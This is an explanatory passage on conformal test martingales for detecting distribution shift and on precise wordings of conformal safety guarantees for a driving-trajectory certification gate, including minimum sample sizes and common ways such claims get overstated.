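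*Conformal test martingales* monitor sessions as they arrive. Each new session gets a p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. If the sessions are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, these p-values are independent and roughly uniform. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling against that uniform distribution. The gambler starts with capital of 1 and multiplies it after each session by a factor that averages at most 1 under exchangeability. For example, the factor can be 2 if the new score is in the top tenth so far and 8/9 otherwise.

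Under exchangeability, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 by Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses for this purpose. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every session, without a further correction for the repeated checks, and reject exchangeability at the 5% level if it reaches 20.

The gambler may look only at the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale allowed to use the full data sequence almost surely stays constant under exchangeability, and so cannot detect anything. *Testing randomness* (2019) shows that conformal martingales, which bet on p-values, can in principle detect a lack of exchangeability at a crude scale. The auditor has to choose a betting rule without knowing what will change. The rule above reacts to unusually large scores and would lose money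 if scores became smaller.

Detection can also take a long time. Suppose the share of Singapore scores in the top tenth doubles to 20%, and there is a long record of earlier Singapore sessions for comparison. The gambler needs roughly 70 sessions to reach 20 when betting on Singapore alone. Suppose instead that the auditor monitors all three cities together, each supplies a third of the sessions, and only Singapore changes. The share of scores in the top tenth then rises to only 13.3%, and the same betting rule loses money on average. Even with the best factors for that small change, the gambler would need more than 500 sessions.

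Passing these tests therefore gives little information about a small group. A city's coverage under a pooled threshold can be low even when all sessions are exchangeable, and these tests don't measure that coverage. No test on recorded sessions can detect next month's roadworks or a cyclist missing from every recording.

### Model wordings

These wordings use alpha = 0.10. "Unsafe" means the true clearance is below the requested buffer, and "eligible" means the session passes the stated filter.

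1. Pooled joint claim: *For a new eligible session from the stated mix of Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, the probability that the gate certifies the trajectory and the trajectory is unsafe is at most 10%, averaged over calibration sets.* The new session must be exchangeable with the calibration sessions, and the issuer must have frozen the planning software before calibration. The minimum is nine calibration sessions.
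2. Accepted items: *With 95% confidence, at most 10% of the trajectories that this gate certifies in the stated population are unsafe.* The test sessions must be independent draws from that population, collected after the issuer froze the gate. The minimum is 29 certified test sessions if none is unsafe, 46 if one is and 61 if two are. At an acceptance rate of 87.3%, it takes about 33 test sessions to get 29 certified ones.
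3. One city: *For a new eligible session in Singapore, the true clearance is at least the certified value with probability at least 90%, averaged over calibration sets.* The new session must be exchangeable with the Singapore calibration sessions, and the threshold must come from their scores alone. The minimum is nine Singapore calibration sessions, or 29 for a version that holds with 95% confidence for the threshold in use.
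4. Accepted items in one city: *With 95% confidence, at most 10% of the Singapore trajectories that this gate certifies are unsafe.* The test sessions must be independent draws from eligible Singapore drives, collected after the issuer froze the gate. The minimum is 29 certified Singapore sessions with none unsafe, or 39 per city for a joint claim about three cities.

Chang and Ahmed's gate certified 30 of 50 Singapore test sessions when it used the single forecast and a separate threshold. If none of the 30 was unsafe, that would be just enough for the claim about accepted items in Singapore, but not for a joint claim about all three cities. Chang and Ahmed don't report unsafe certifications by city.

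Small changes of wording can turn the pooled joint claim into one of the stronger claims:

- "At most 10% of certified trajectories are unsafe" changes the denominator from all eligible sessions to certified ones. From the joint claim alone, the ceiling is 10% divided by the acceptance rate.
- "At most 10% in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore" sounds like a promise for each city. Adding "combined" and stating the mix prevents this.
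- "A certified trajectory in Singapore is safe with probability 90%" makes both mistakes at once.
- "We are 90% confident in this gate" treats alpha as if it were delta.
- "The false certification rate was 2%" leaves out whether the denominator is all test sessions or only the certified ones.
- "Coverage was 87%" can mean two things. Zhou and Wang use "coverage" for the acceptance rate, while Chang and Ahmed use it for the share of sessions in which the bound held.
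- "Certified for crash records" or "certified for driving" drops the population. Rafe and Das avoid this by saying that their guarantee covers random holdouts of completed records, and that use in other counties, in other years or at the time of a crash report falls outside it.
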